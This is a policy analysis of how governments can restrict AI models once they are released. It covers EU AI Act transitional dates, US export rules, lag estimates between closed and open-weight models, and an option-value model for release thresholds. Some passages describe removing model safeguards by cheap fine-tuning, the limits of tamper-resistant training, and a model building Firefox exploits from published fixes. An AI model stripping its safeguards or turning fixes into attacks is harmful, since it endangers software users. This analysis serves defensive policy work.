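In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was paying a host to run the model rather than using a private copy, the host could have closed the account.

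The drawbacks of a restriction are fairly definite, unlike these benefits. Companies would pay more for AI or spend months replacing a model, and defenders would lose a tool that attackers kept. A government could reduce these drawbacks by restricting only models that fail a test for dangerous abilities, as MacCarthy proposes, rather than every model from a particular country. It would then need to be confident in the test and explain why an American model with the same abilities should stay available.

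### Safeguards that survive modification

All these measures target people because nobody can control the file. Some researchers are trying to build models that stay unhelpful to attackers even after the attackers train them further. Ordinary safeguards are still cheap to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing them from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it further on harmless data, as Tse and colleagues point out.

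During training, developers can repeatedly fine-tune a model as an attacker would, then adjust its weights so that the fine-tuning stops working. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced a method of this kind that withstood many of the attacks it was tested against. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) found that even small changes to an attack could defeat such defences. Before release, developers have to anticipate every attack that people might try over the following years.

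Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data. The resulting models were much harder to retrain for dangerous biology than models with ordinary safeguards, and performed about as well on unrelated subjects. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. An attacker with enough computing power and enough of the missing texts could also train the model on them.

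Removing data looks more promising for biology than for cyberattacks. A model can serve most purposes well without knowing how to make a virus more dangerous. But finding flaws in software takes the same skills as writing and repairing it, so removing those skills would also ruin the model for programmers. Neither approach helps with weights that people have already downloaded, and both depend on developers' willingness to use them.

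## How do AI laws treat models released before the rules?

Officials improvised their responses to Fable 5 and Kimi K3 after people had begun to use the models. Some AI laws instead settle in advance what happens to existing models. The most detailed provision is Article 111 of the EU's AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026. American and Chinese rules mostly have no cut-off date and depend on other factors, such as whether a model's weights are public or whether its developer releases something new.

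### The dates in Article 111

The table shows the exemptions in *Article 111* as they now stand.

| Type of system | Exempt if on the EU market before | What ends the exemption | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | The deadline of 2 August 2027 | None |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | A significant change in design | Cut-off was 2 August 2026 |
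| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 | A significant change in design | Cut-off was 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | The same two dates | The deadline of 2 August 2030, or an earlier significant change | Only the cut-off moved |
| Components of large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | The deadline of 31 December 2030 | None |
| Generators of synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | The deadline of 2 December 2026 | New exemption |

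### General-purpose models

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. For models on the EU market before 2 August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

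The cut-off applies to the date a model first became available in the EU. A model that launched in the United States in July 2025 and reached Europe in September missed it. A provider could also meet the cut-off without a public launch. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it provides to others.

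The two-year grace period gives older models less of an advantage than its length suggests. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026, so newer models also had a year without fines. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission also promised "particular consideration" to companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market by the cut-off, which may reduce the advantage that exemptions usually give established firms.

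Part of the exemption may last beyond 2027. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn data if this is impossible for actions already taken, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such gap. This fits Shavell's case for exempting precautions that are expensive to redo.

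### A model released in July 2025 and modified in 2026

A month before the cut-off, it was still unclear whether a modified version of an exempt model would also be exempt. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) favoured exempting every modified version and called it "farcical" to regulate a small tweak to an exempt model. It also doubted that a company could usefully document its changes to a model whose maker had not yet documented the original. Fines were a year away, but private parties could sue over a non-compliant version from the first day.

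Under the Commission's guidelines, published later that month, whether a changed model counts as new depends on who changes it. Changes the original provider makes after the first large training run are part of the same model, and the 2027 deadline covers that model for its whole life. Another company becomes the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly. The rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

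Suppose Company A trained a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and released it in the EU in July 2025. A third of that compute is 2 × 10^24 operations. In spring 2026, three companies train the model further and release their versions.

| Company | Further training (operations) | Share of the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the original provider | 3 × 10^24 | 50% | Same model; A has until 2 August 2027 |
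| B, a retailer | 1 × 10^22 | 0.2% | B does not become a provider |
| C, another developer | 3 × 10^24 | 50% | New model; C must comply from its release |

A and C did the same amount of training, but A has more than a year longer to comply. C only has to document its own modification and the data it added, which partly answers the law firm's objection. However, C must still describe changes to a model that A does not have to document until 2027.

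C may not know how much computation A used. If it can't estimate the figure either, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^23, the level at which a model normally counts as general-purpose. C's limit then falls from 2 × 10^24 operations to about 3.3 × 10^22, which is 60 times lower. A developer that keeps its training figures secret therefore makes it more likely that companies building on its model will take on a provider's duties. (For models that already pose systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^25.)

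Company A has used 9 × 10^24 operations in total. Another 2 × 10^24 would take the model past 10^25, where the Act presumes systemic risk. On a plain reading of the guidelines, A would have until August 2027 to meet even the stricter requirements, because it is still the same model. A could perhaps sell the result under a new name. This would be risky, though, because the guidelines aren't binding and, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

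This generous reading lets Company A fix a dangerous flaw without bringing its deadline forward, whereas the owner of an old power plant could lose its exemption by improving the plant. But it may also let a much more capable model keep the old deadline. That seems tolerable for an exemption that ends in 2027, but would be much harder to defend for a permanent one.

### Did the high-risk cut-off move?

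The exemption for most high-risk systems is permanent unless the design changes significantly. It originally covered systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The amended article replaces that date with "the date of application of Chapter III", the part of the Act that contains the high-risk rules. The cut-off therefore moved with the postponed deadlines, by 16 months for stand-alone systems and two years for those built into products.

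According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, only nine days before the old cut-off. Companies that had hurried to launch a system by August gained nothing from hurrying, though they had some warning because the European Parliament had adopted its position in mid-June.

The new wording is a little imprecise, because Chapter III doesn't have a single starting date. As *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows, its fourth section, on the bodies that certify AI systems, has applied since August 2025. A lawyer reading the article literally could argue about which date it means. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, point to the date on which the relevant high-risk rules begin, and a court would probably agree.

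According to the recitals of the amending law, a provider that has lawfully supplied one unit of a system before the cut-off may go on supplying others of the same type and model, without certification, as long as the design stays the same. The AI Act therefore exempts a design, whereas the American gun ban of 1994 exempted individual guns, each of which had to be made before the deadline. A firm could sell its software for ranking job applicants to one customer in November 2027 and to thousands more in the 2030s. It would not need to stockpile anything, and qualifying would cost it almost nothing if the product were ready.

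### What counts as a significant change?

Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the system's first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A conformity assessment is a check, usually before sale, that a system meets the rules. But an exempt system may never have had one, so there may be no assessment to show whether a change was planned.

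The 2026 recitals are also unclear about small changes such as minor bug fixes. They let sales continue while the design "remains unchanged" and require full compliance after "any significant change". Article 111 itself mentions only significant changes, so a small fix probably doesn't trigger full compliance, but a cautious provider might still delay one.

It may also be hard to decide which system has changed. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) finds little guidance on where one AI system ends and another begins. The Commission's draft guidelines treat several connected AI systems as a single system for high-risk classification. If regulators take the same approach to Article 111, replacing one component could end the exemption for all the connected systems.

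Many products are built on another company's hosted model. When the host retires that model, the product's maker has to switch to a different one, which may well count as a significant change. In that case the exemption would last only as long as the host kept the old model running.

A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. Slaughter and May see a degree of "legal fiction" in this, because many of those duties depend on knowing how the system works internally, which a customer may not.

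### Public authorities and EU databases

High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The amendment moved the cut-off later but kept this deadline, so the time between the two fell from four years to 32 months for stand-alone systems and 24 months for those built into products. An authority that buys an exempt system late in 2027 therefore has little time to make it comply.

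The EU's large databases hold records on matters such as visas, asylum applications and border crossings. AI components in service there before 2 August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply, the latest deadline in the article. Official evaluations of each database must take the Act's requirements into account, but this is weaker than having to meet them. The people whose records these systems process have little choice about using them, so the public has more at stake in this exemption than in most.

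### Generators of synthetic content

The amendment's new exemption covers systems that generate images, audio, video or text. Since 2 August 2026 their providers have had to mark the output in a form that computers can detect. Providers of systems already on the market had four extra months, until 2 December. This was the first grace period in Article 111 to run out.

The marking rule applies to an old system's new output, but William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) reports that nobody has to go back and mark content generated before 2 August. A separate duty to label certain AI-generated text for readers does cover text written earlier if somebody publishes it after that date.

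Slaughter and May report that Anthropic built its text watermark into its models worldwide and explicitly linked the decision to the AI Act. The watermark slightly influences which words the models produce, which angered some users. Slaughter and May suspect that the company may also have wanted to avoid the expense of running a separate version for Europe. The provider of an older open-weight image generator can't make anyone switch to a version that marks its images, and the same is true of other safeguards.

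### The American rule on model weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to the list of items that need an export licence, regardless of when the models were trained. The new entry was Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, it did not cover weights that were freely available to the public.

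According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a second exclusion covered any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If the most advanced published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be over the basic limit but still exempt. If another developer then published a model that took 8 × 10^26, closed models below that level would become exempt too.

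Each open release could therefore raise the level at which control began, which tied the control to the availability floor, at least in principle. An appendix to *Finding Common Ground* had suggested a similar automatic index for supercomputers in 1991.

The rule compared training operations rather than abilities. DeepSeek published R1 five days after the rule came out. R1 rivalled leading American models but took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so it improved what was freely available without raising the limit. An inefficient open model could have raised the limit without giving foreigners anything better than they already had.

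Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance, or ask the Commerce Department to do it. ArentFox Schiff expected exporters to have trouble comparing their models with an open model. The comparison would have been especially difficult if the open model's developer had not disclosed how much computation it used.

The rule also tried to cover models that did not yet exist. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* tells cloud companies that helping to train a covered model is a warning sign if the customer is a company with its headquarters or parent in certain places.

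### A rule that nobody enforced

Companies were due to start complying with most of the framework on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework and planned to repeal it. The department did not send a final rule to the White House for review until 26 February 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The plan had been to repeal only portions of the framework.

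GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated 12 May, found that the framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The department argued that its announcement was only a first step. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not final, but concluded that the decision to stop enforcement was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. When officials acted against Fable 5 a month later, they used a private letter to one company, although a general control on weights apparently remained in the regulations.

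Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, says existing American controls on AI software target only niche closed-weight models. She thinks many broader controls would be ineffective. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, officials weigh three things before they control an emerging technology: its development in foreign countries, the effect of a control on American development, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread abroad. GAO and the Commerce Department argued over much the same issues in the case of fast computers.

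### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A model released before 2026 needs no report until its developer releases such a version.

SB 53 still covers older models in part, because some of its duties apply to the company rather than to a particular release. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which older models can cause too.

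The law doesn't define a substantial modification but requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. This lets developers choose a lenient test, but outsiders can read it and compare it with other companies' tests.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and also requires reports for new and substantially modified models. Developers generally have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

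Neither state's law gives officials a general power to withdraw a model, and the consequences of modifying an old one are mild. A power company that lost its exemption might have to buy a scrubber for tens of millions of dollars, whereas an AI developer has to write a report, mostly about tests it has probably run anyway. AI developers therefore have much less reason than power companies to avoid improvements.

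### The June order and Anthropic's bill

The federal executive order of 2 June 2026 focuses on models before their release. Slaughter and May describe the resulting framework as voluntary and say it gives the government early access to "covered frontier models". Such a scheme does not cover a model that is already public, though it can apply to the developer's next one. Released models can still be restricted under other laws. Ten days after the order, the government used export law to stop Anthropic from offering Fable 5, which had been out for three days.

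A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would make such a withdrawal harder. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

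If a similar test had applied in June, officials would have had to present their evidence about Amazon's bypass to a judge. Based on the public record, they would have struggled to show that one narrow gap in Fable 5's safeguards made a catastrophe imminent. The bill's standard is also stricter for the government than the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed. In a passage that Slaughter and May quote, he wanted releases "blocked or reversed" if models failed to meet high standards of safety, which can happen long before anyone can prove that disaster is close.

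A requirement to show imminent risk is also much less useful for open-weight models, because people may have been downloading the model for months by the time a government convinces a judge. If the model is hosted, the government can wait until the danger is clear and still end access within hours.

### China's draft export list

China published a draft export list on 16 October 2026 that includes criteria for AI models. The list excludes access through programming interfaces, which let a customer's software send requests to a hosted model. A Chinese company could therefore keep serving foreign customers from its own servers, even if it needed permission to send them the model itself.

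This is nearly the reverse of the American order in June, which treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as requiring an export licence. The Chinese approach better reflects the technical difference between hosted access and a copied file. But no version of the final list can recover weights that people abroad have already downloaded.

Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 in the same month. This was the last step of its staged release, so the timing alone is not evidence that the company was trying to pre-empt the list.

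### Have developers timed releases around these dates?

There is no public evidence that a developer brought a release forward to qualify for one of these exemptions, or delayed a modification to keep one. The best-known releases around the EU's 2025 cut-off came just after it. OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August and GPT-5 on 7 August, three and five days too late to get two more years to comply. If the exemption had been worth much to OpenAI, it would presumably have tried to launch a week earlier.

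The lack of a visible rush makes sense because developers often replace a leading model within a year, so a 2027 deadline was of little use to a model launched in 2025, especially with no fines before August 2026. Competition probably affects launch dates far more. A small effect would also be hard to detect, because a company could have qualified for the 2027 deadline by using its model internally, and companies seldom explain their choice of launch date.

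The high-risk exemption gives companies a stronger reason to launch early, because it can last indefinitely and one sale is enough to qualify. But its first cut-off is still a year away. A useful study would compare launches in late 2027 with launches of similar software that the high-risk rules don't cover, much as Roth and Koper compared assault weapons with cheap pistols.

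## How long does a new capability stay controllable?

A government can restrict a dangerous capability much more easily while only hosted models have it. How long this advantage lasts depends on how soon someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, and then on how soon such a model can run on a home computer.

The *lag* is the time between the first hosted model with an ability and the first comparable open-weight model. Most estimates from 2026 put it between two and eight months. The ability seems to take up to a year to reach a home computer.

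### How researchers measure the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate and uses the simplest method. For each open-weight model, it counts back from the release date to the first public closed model that scored at least as high on an index of general ability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

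These figures are for release day, when the lag is shortest. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

Epoch AI, a research group, avoided this problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average was four months on its own index, which combines many *benchmarks*, or standard tests. To allow for error in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This standard is lenient, and the lag would have been six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's.

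The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares models using a method from school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. It estimates each model's ability *θ* and each task's difficulty *δ* together. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task where DeepSeek's model succeeds half the time. CAISI put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind.

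*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. Testers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, and ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the network attack. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and a model may get stuck for reasons unrelated to hacking.

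Bengio and colleagues reviewed existing research and ran no tests of their own. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) says they repeat an Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year. Zhang credits that estimate to two researchers whose 2025 study for Epoch covered models that fit on consumer hardware, so the estimate may describe a later stage of the spread than the other figures do.

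The table adds two more results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with earlier American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on Epoch's index of hacking skills.

| Source | Published in 2026 | What it measured | Lag | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | February | Earlier research | 6–12 months | Relies on a 2025 estimate |
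| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months | Covers Chinese models only |
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | 4 months | 6 months under a stricter test |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4–7 months | Few simulated networks |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, overall and hacking | 6 and 4 months | Results vary by benchmark |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6–7 months | One leading open model |
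| Raschka | December | General ability | 2 months at release, then 3 | Excludes private models |

These numbers show no clear trend. Epoch's average lag for general ability was three months for 2023 to October 2025, slightly shorter than in 2026. AISI's lag for hacking was 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025 and has since fallen. But AISI warned that open models might not quickly repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

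### Why the estimates differ

How Kimi K3 compares with the leading American models depends on the test. In July 2026 it beat them at designing web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On Raschka's general index it was 95 days behind. In a joint assessment of its hacking skills, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The result is preliminary and comes from a small set of tests, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

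A dangerous skill can also spread faster than general ability. Zhang describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons before publishing it in August 2025. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The top models all scored within five points of the estimated score of a human expert, so the test may have been too easy to separate them. Either way, an average lag of four months is a poor guide to the lag for any particular skill.

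Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and kept some of them private. On a popular public test of software repair, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a longer lag on private tests (8–10 months) than on public ones (4–6 months).

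The private tests are probably the better guide to what an attacker could do, since a real target won't appear in a public test. But open models can also be more capable than their scores suggest, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the ones it tested, whereas a determined attacker would.

All these estimates start from the day a closed model became available to outsiders. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The published lag is four months, but the ability existed for seven months before anyone could download a model that had it. Governments and defenders can use the extra three months only if the company tells them about the model.

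### From a data centre to a home computer

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 study that found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best closed models within a year. This is the oldest estimate here, but Epoch's 2026 scores are consistent with it. A Qwen model with 35 billion weights scored 144.9, and Epoch lists it as a hosted version from February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 about ten months earlier, and the margins of error overlap. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size needs 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card.

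Hacking ability had not come that far by autumn 2026, but it no longer required a model as large as K3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 160 gigabytes, the capacity of two data-centre chips, and the model needs some working memory on top of that. K3 would need 18 chips of the same kind.

If Epoch's one-year pattern held for hacking, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would run on a good home computer by about spring 2027. That is only an extrapolation, and it could be wrong because general knowledge and short answers may fit into a small model more easily than the ability to plan a long attack.

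### What shortens the lag

Distillation helps followers catch up, because it spares them much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that distilled models do well on selected benchmarks but don't match the original's full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the hacking skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

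Both could be right about different models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results on exploits. If the stronger model's safeguards blocked questions about exploits, K3 would have had few good answers to learn from. Safeguards on a hosted model may therefore slow the spread of a skill to other models as well as its direct misuse.

Cheaper computing also helps capabilities spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. Once a model's weights are public, more efficient designs and competition between hosts reduce the cost of using it. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it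 for the price of one with Opus.

### What could lengthen it

Limits on chips are the main tool governments have for slowing the spread of new capabilities. Bogaart and colleagues put China's share of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 at about 10 percent, against 72 percent for the United States. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so a chip shortage slows development of the models that usually set the availability floor. These developers have still stayed within months of the American leaders, though the lag might have been shorter without the shortage.

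Closed developers can also keep their methods secret and give new models only to selected users, which leaves competitors with fewer outputs to copy. But independent researchers then learn less too.

The lag would probably grow most if developers stopped publishing weights. Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only through hosted access, although both companies had published many earlier models. By Raschka's figures, the lag on 3 December would have been about six months without the Chinese models, instead of three. But one strong developer that keeps publishing is enough to keep the lag short, and Amazon's release of Ergo shows that companies outside China also have reasons to publish.

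### How a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding better training methods, data and model designs that produce the same ability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that this *algorithmic efficiency* improves about sixfold a year. Suppose that at the start of 2026, training a model with a certain ability took 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law.

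| Start of year | Operations needed for the same ability | Share of the 2026 amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 100% |
| 2027 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17% |
| 2028 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8% |
| 2029 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 0.5% |

After about 15 months, the ability would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25. After three years it would take 1/216 of the original computation, slightly less than Epoch estimates for gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The three-year reduction would be 27-fold at a rate of threefold a year and 1,000-fold at tenfold a year. Even the slowest of these rates would take the ability well below the original threshold.

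GPT-4 is above the EU's training-compute threshold, but the much stronger Kimi K2.5 is below it. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023 and gives it a capability score of 126. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations and scored 148, close to GPT-5's 150.

A compute threshold also works badly when developers improve a model after its initial training. Bengio and colleagues found that a growing share of progress comes from this later stage. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all its gains to later training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploiting flaws, and Z.AI reported that this ability grew faster than it had expected. The extra training counts towards a model's total compute, but it may increase that total much less than it improves the model's hacking skills.

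A fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering the abilities that lawmakers had in mind. The old export limits on computers had the opposite problem, because they came to cover ordinary machines that nobody had meant to control. An AI threshold will probably still cover the companies that reach a new ability first, because they keep training larger models. But it will miss many of those that reproduce the ability later, including some that publish their weights.

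### The lag and the speed of rule-making

Few governments make rules within four to seven months. The table gives some dated examples from earlier cases.

| Measure | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 | Release, 9 June 2026 | Order, 12 June 2026 | 3 days |
| US export rule on model weights | Publication, January 2025 | Planned start, 15 May 2025 | 4 months, then dropped |
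| FCC ban on selling older Chinese equipment | New power, October 2025 | In force, 16 July 2026 | About 9 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signature, December 2025 | In force, 1 January 2027 | About 12 months |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force, August 2025 | First possible fines, August 2026 | 12 months |
| US export limit on computers | January 1996 | Next increase, July 1999 | 42 months |

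Most of these periods don't include the time it took to write the rule. Rules also may not last. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety in January 2025. Six months later, the United States had no enforceable framework specifically for open-weight models.

The order on Fable 5 was fast because officials used existing powers and targeted only one company. A government that starts drafting a law when a dangerous ability first appears will probably finish after the ability is free to download. If it waits until an open-weight model is announced, it may have only about two weeks, which may be enough to test the model but is hardly enough to pass a law. Moonshot announced K3 eleven days before publishing the weights, and the joint British and American assessment came out on the seventh day. Z.AI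 delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety tests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for good evidence. A short lag makes waiting riskier. Officials could reduce the problem by deciding beforehand what they will do if a closed model shows a particular ability, so that they can use the months of the lag to carry out their plan.

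### What defenders can do in the meantime

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 because it expected other models to catch up. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits on its own, arrived four to five months after Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but Barry's longer estimate suggests the defenders' lead was at least this long.

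After defenders find a flaw, somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it. Suppose defenders have five months. If arranging access takes one month, and finding and fixing a flaw takes two, users have two months to update. That is plenty of time for a phone that updates itself overnight, but it may be too short for a hospital that updates its equipment twice a year.

Publishing a fix can even help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. This was a controlled test, but it shows that software makers need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

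The number of flaws can also overwhelm the people who deal with them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious disclosures that some called "Black October", and cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain. Lambert took this partly as a good sign, because more people were working to repair the internet, but he expected the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

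A head start of a few months probably helps defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but new vaccines, laboratory controls and stocks of protective equipment take much longer. If gpt-oss-120b was as close to OpenAI's best model as its laboratory test suggested, defenders in biology had almost no head start.

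## Where should a capability threshold be set if release cannot be undone?

If a dangerous ability will be free to download within months of its first appearance, a government must decide in advance where controls should begin. Economists have studied this kind of choice since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when it makes sense to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. An owner who leaves a forest standing can still cut it down next year, after learning more about what it is worth. Economists call the value of being able to wait for that information *option value*.

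Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. He showed that people who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. Even someone who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about average results should give something up to keep a choice open, provided that useful information will arrive in time.

### A two-period example

Suppose a new AI model would bring the public a benefit of B = 10 in each of two periods. With probability p, the model is dangerous and also causes harm of H = 150 in each period that people can use it. Researchers will know by the end of the first period whether it is dangerous, even if the developer has not released it.

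The developer has three choices:

- If it waits, it gets nothing in the first period and releases the model in the second only if it is safe. The expected value is (1 − p)B.
- If it releases a hosted model now, the first period is worth B − pH on average. It switches the model off if it turns out to be dangerous, so the second period adds (1 − p)B.
- If it publishes the weights now, nobody can withdraw them. Both periods are worth B − pH, which makes 2B − 2pH in total.

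Hosting now and waiting lead to the same second period, so the choice between them depends only on the first. Hosting is better if B − pH is above zero, or equivalently if p is below B/H. With these numbers, the limit is 10/150, or about 6.7 percent.

Publishing the weights is better than waiting if 2B − 2pH is greater than (1 − p)B. This simplifies to B > p(2H − B), so publishing is better only if p is below B/(2H − B), which is 10/290, or about 3.4 percent.

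| Chance that the model is dangerous | Wait | Host now | Publish weights now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 16.8 | 14 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 12 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 | −10 |

The middle row shows the mistake that Henry described. At a 5 percent chance of danger, publishing the weights is worth 5 on average, and waiting one period is worth almost twice as much. Someone who compares publishing only with never releasing the model would think publishing is a good idea.

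The limit for open weights also depends on how long people use the model. If there were ten periods instead of two, it would fall to 0.7 percent, while the limit for a hosted model would stay at 6.7 percent. But if a rival is going to publish similar weights after the first period, the later harm will happen whatever this developer does, so the limit for open weights rises to 6.7 percent too.

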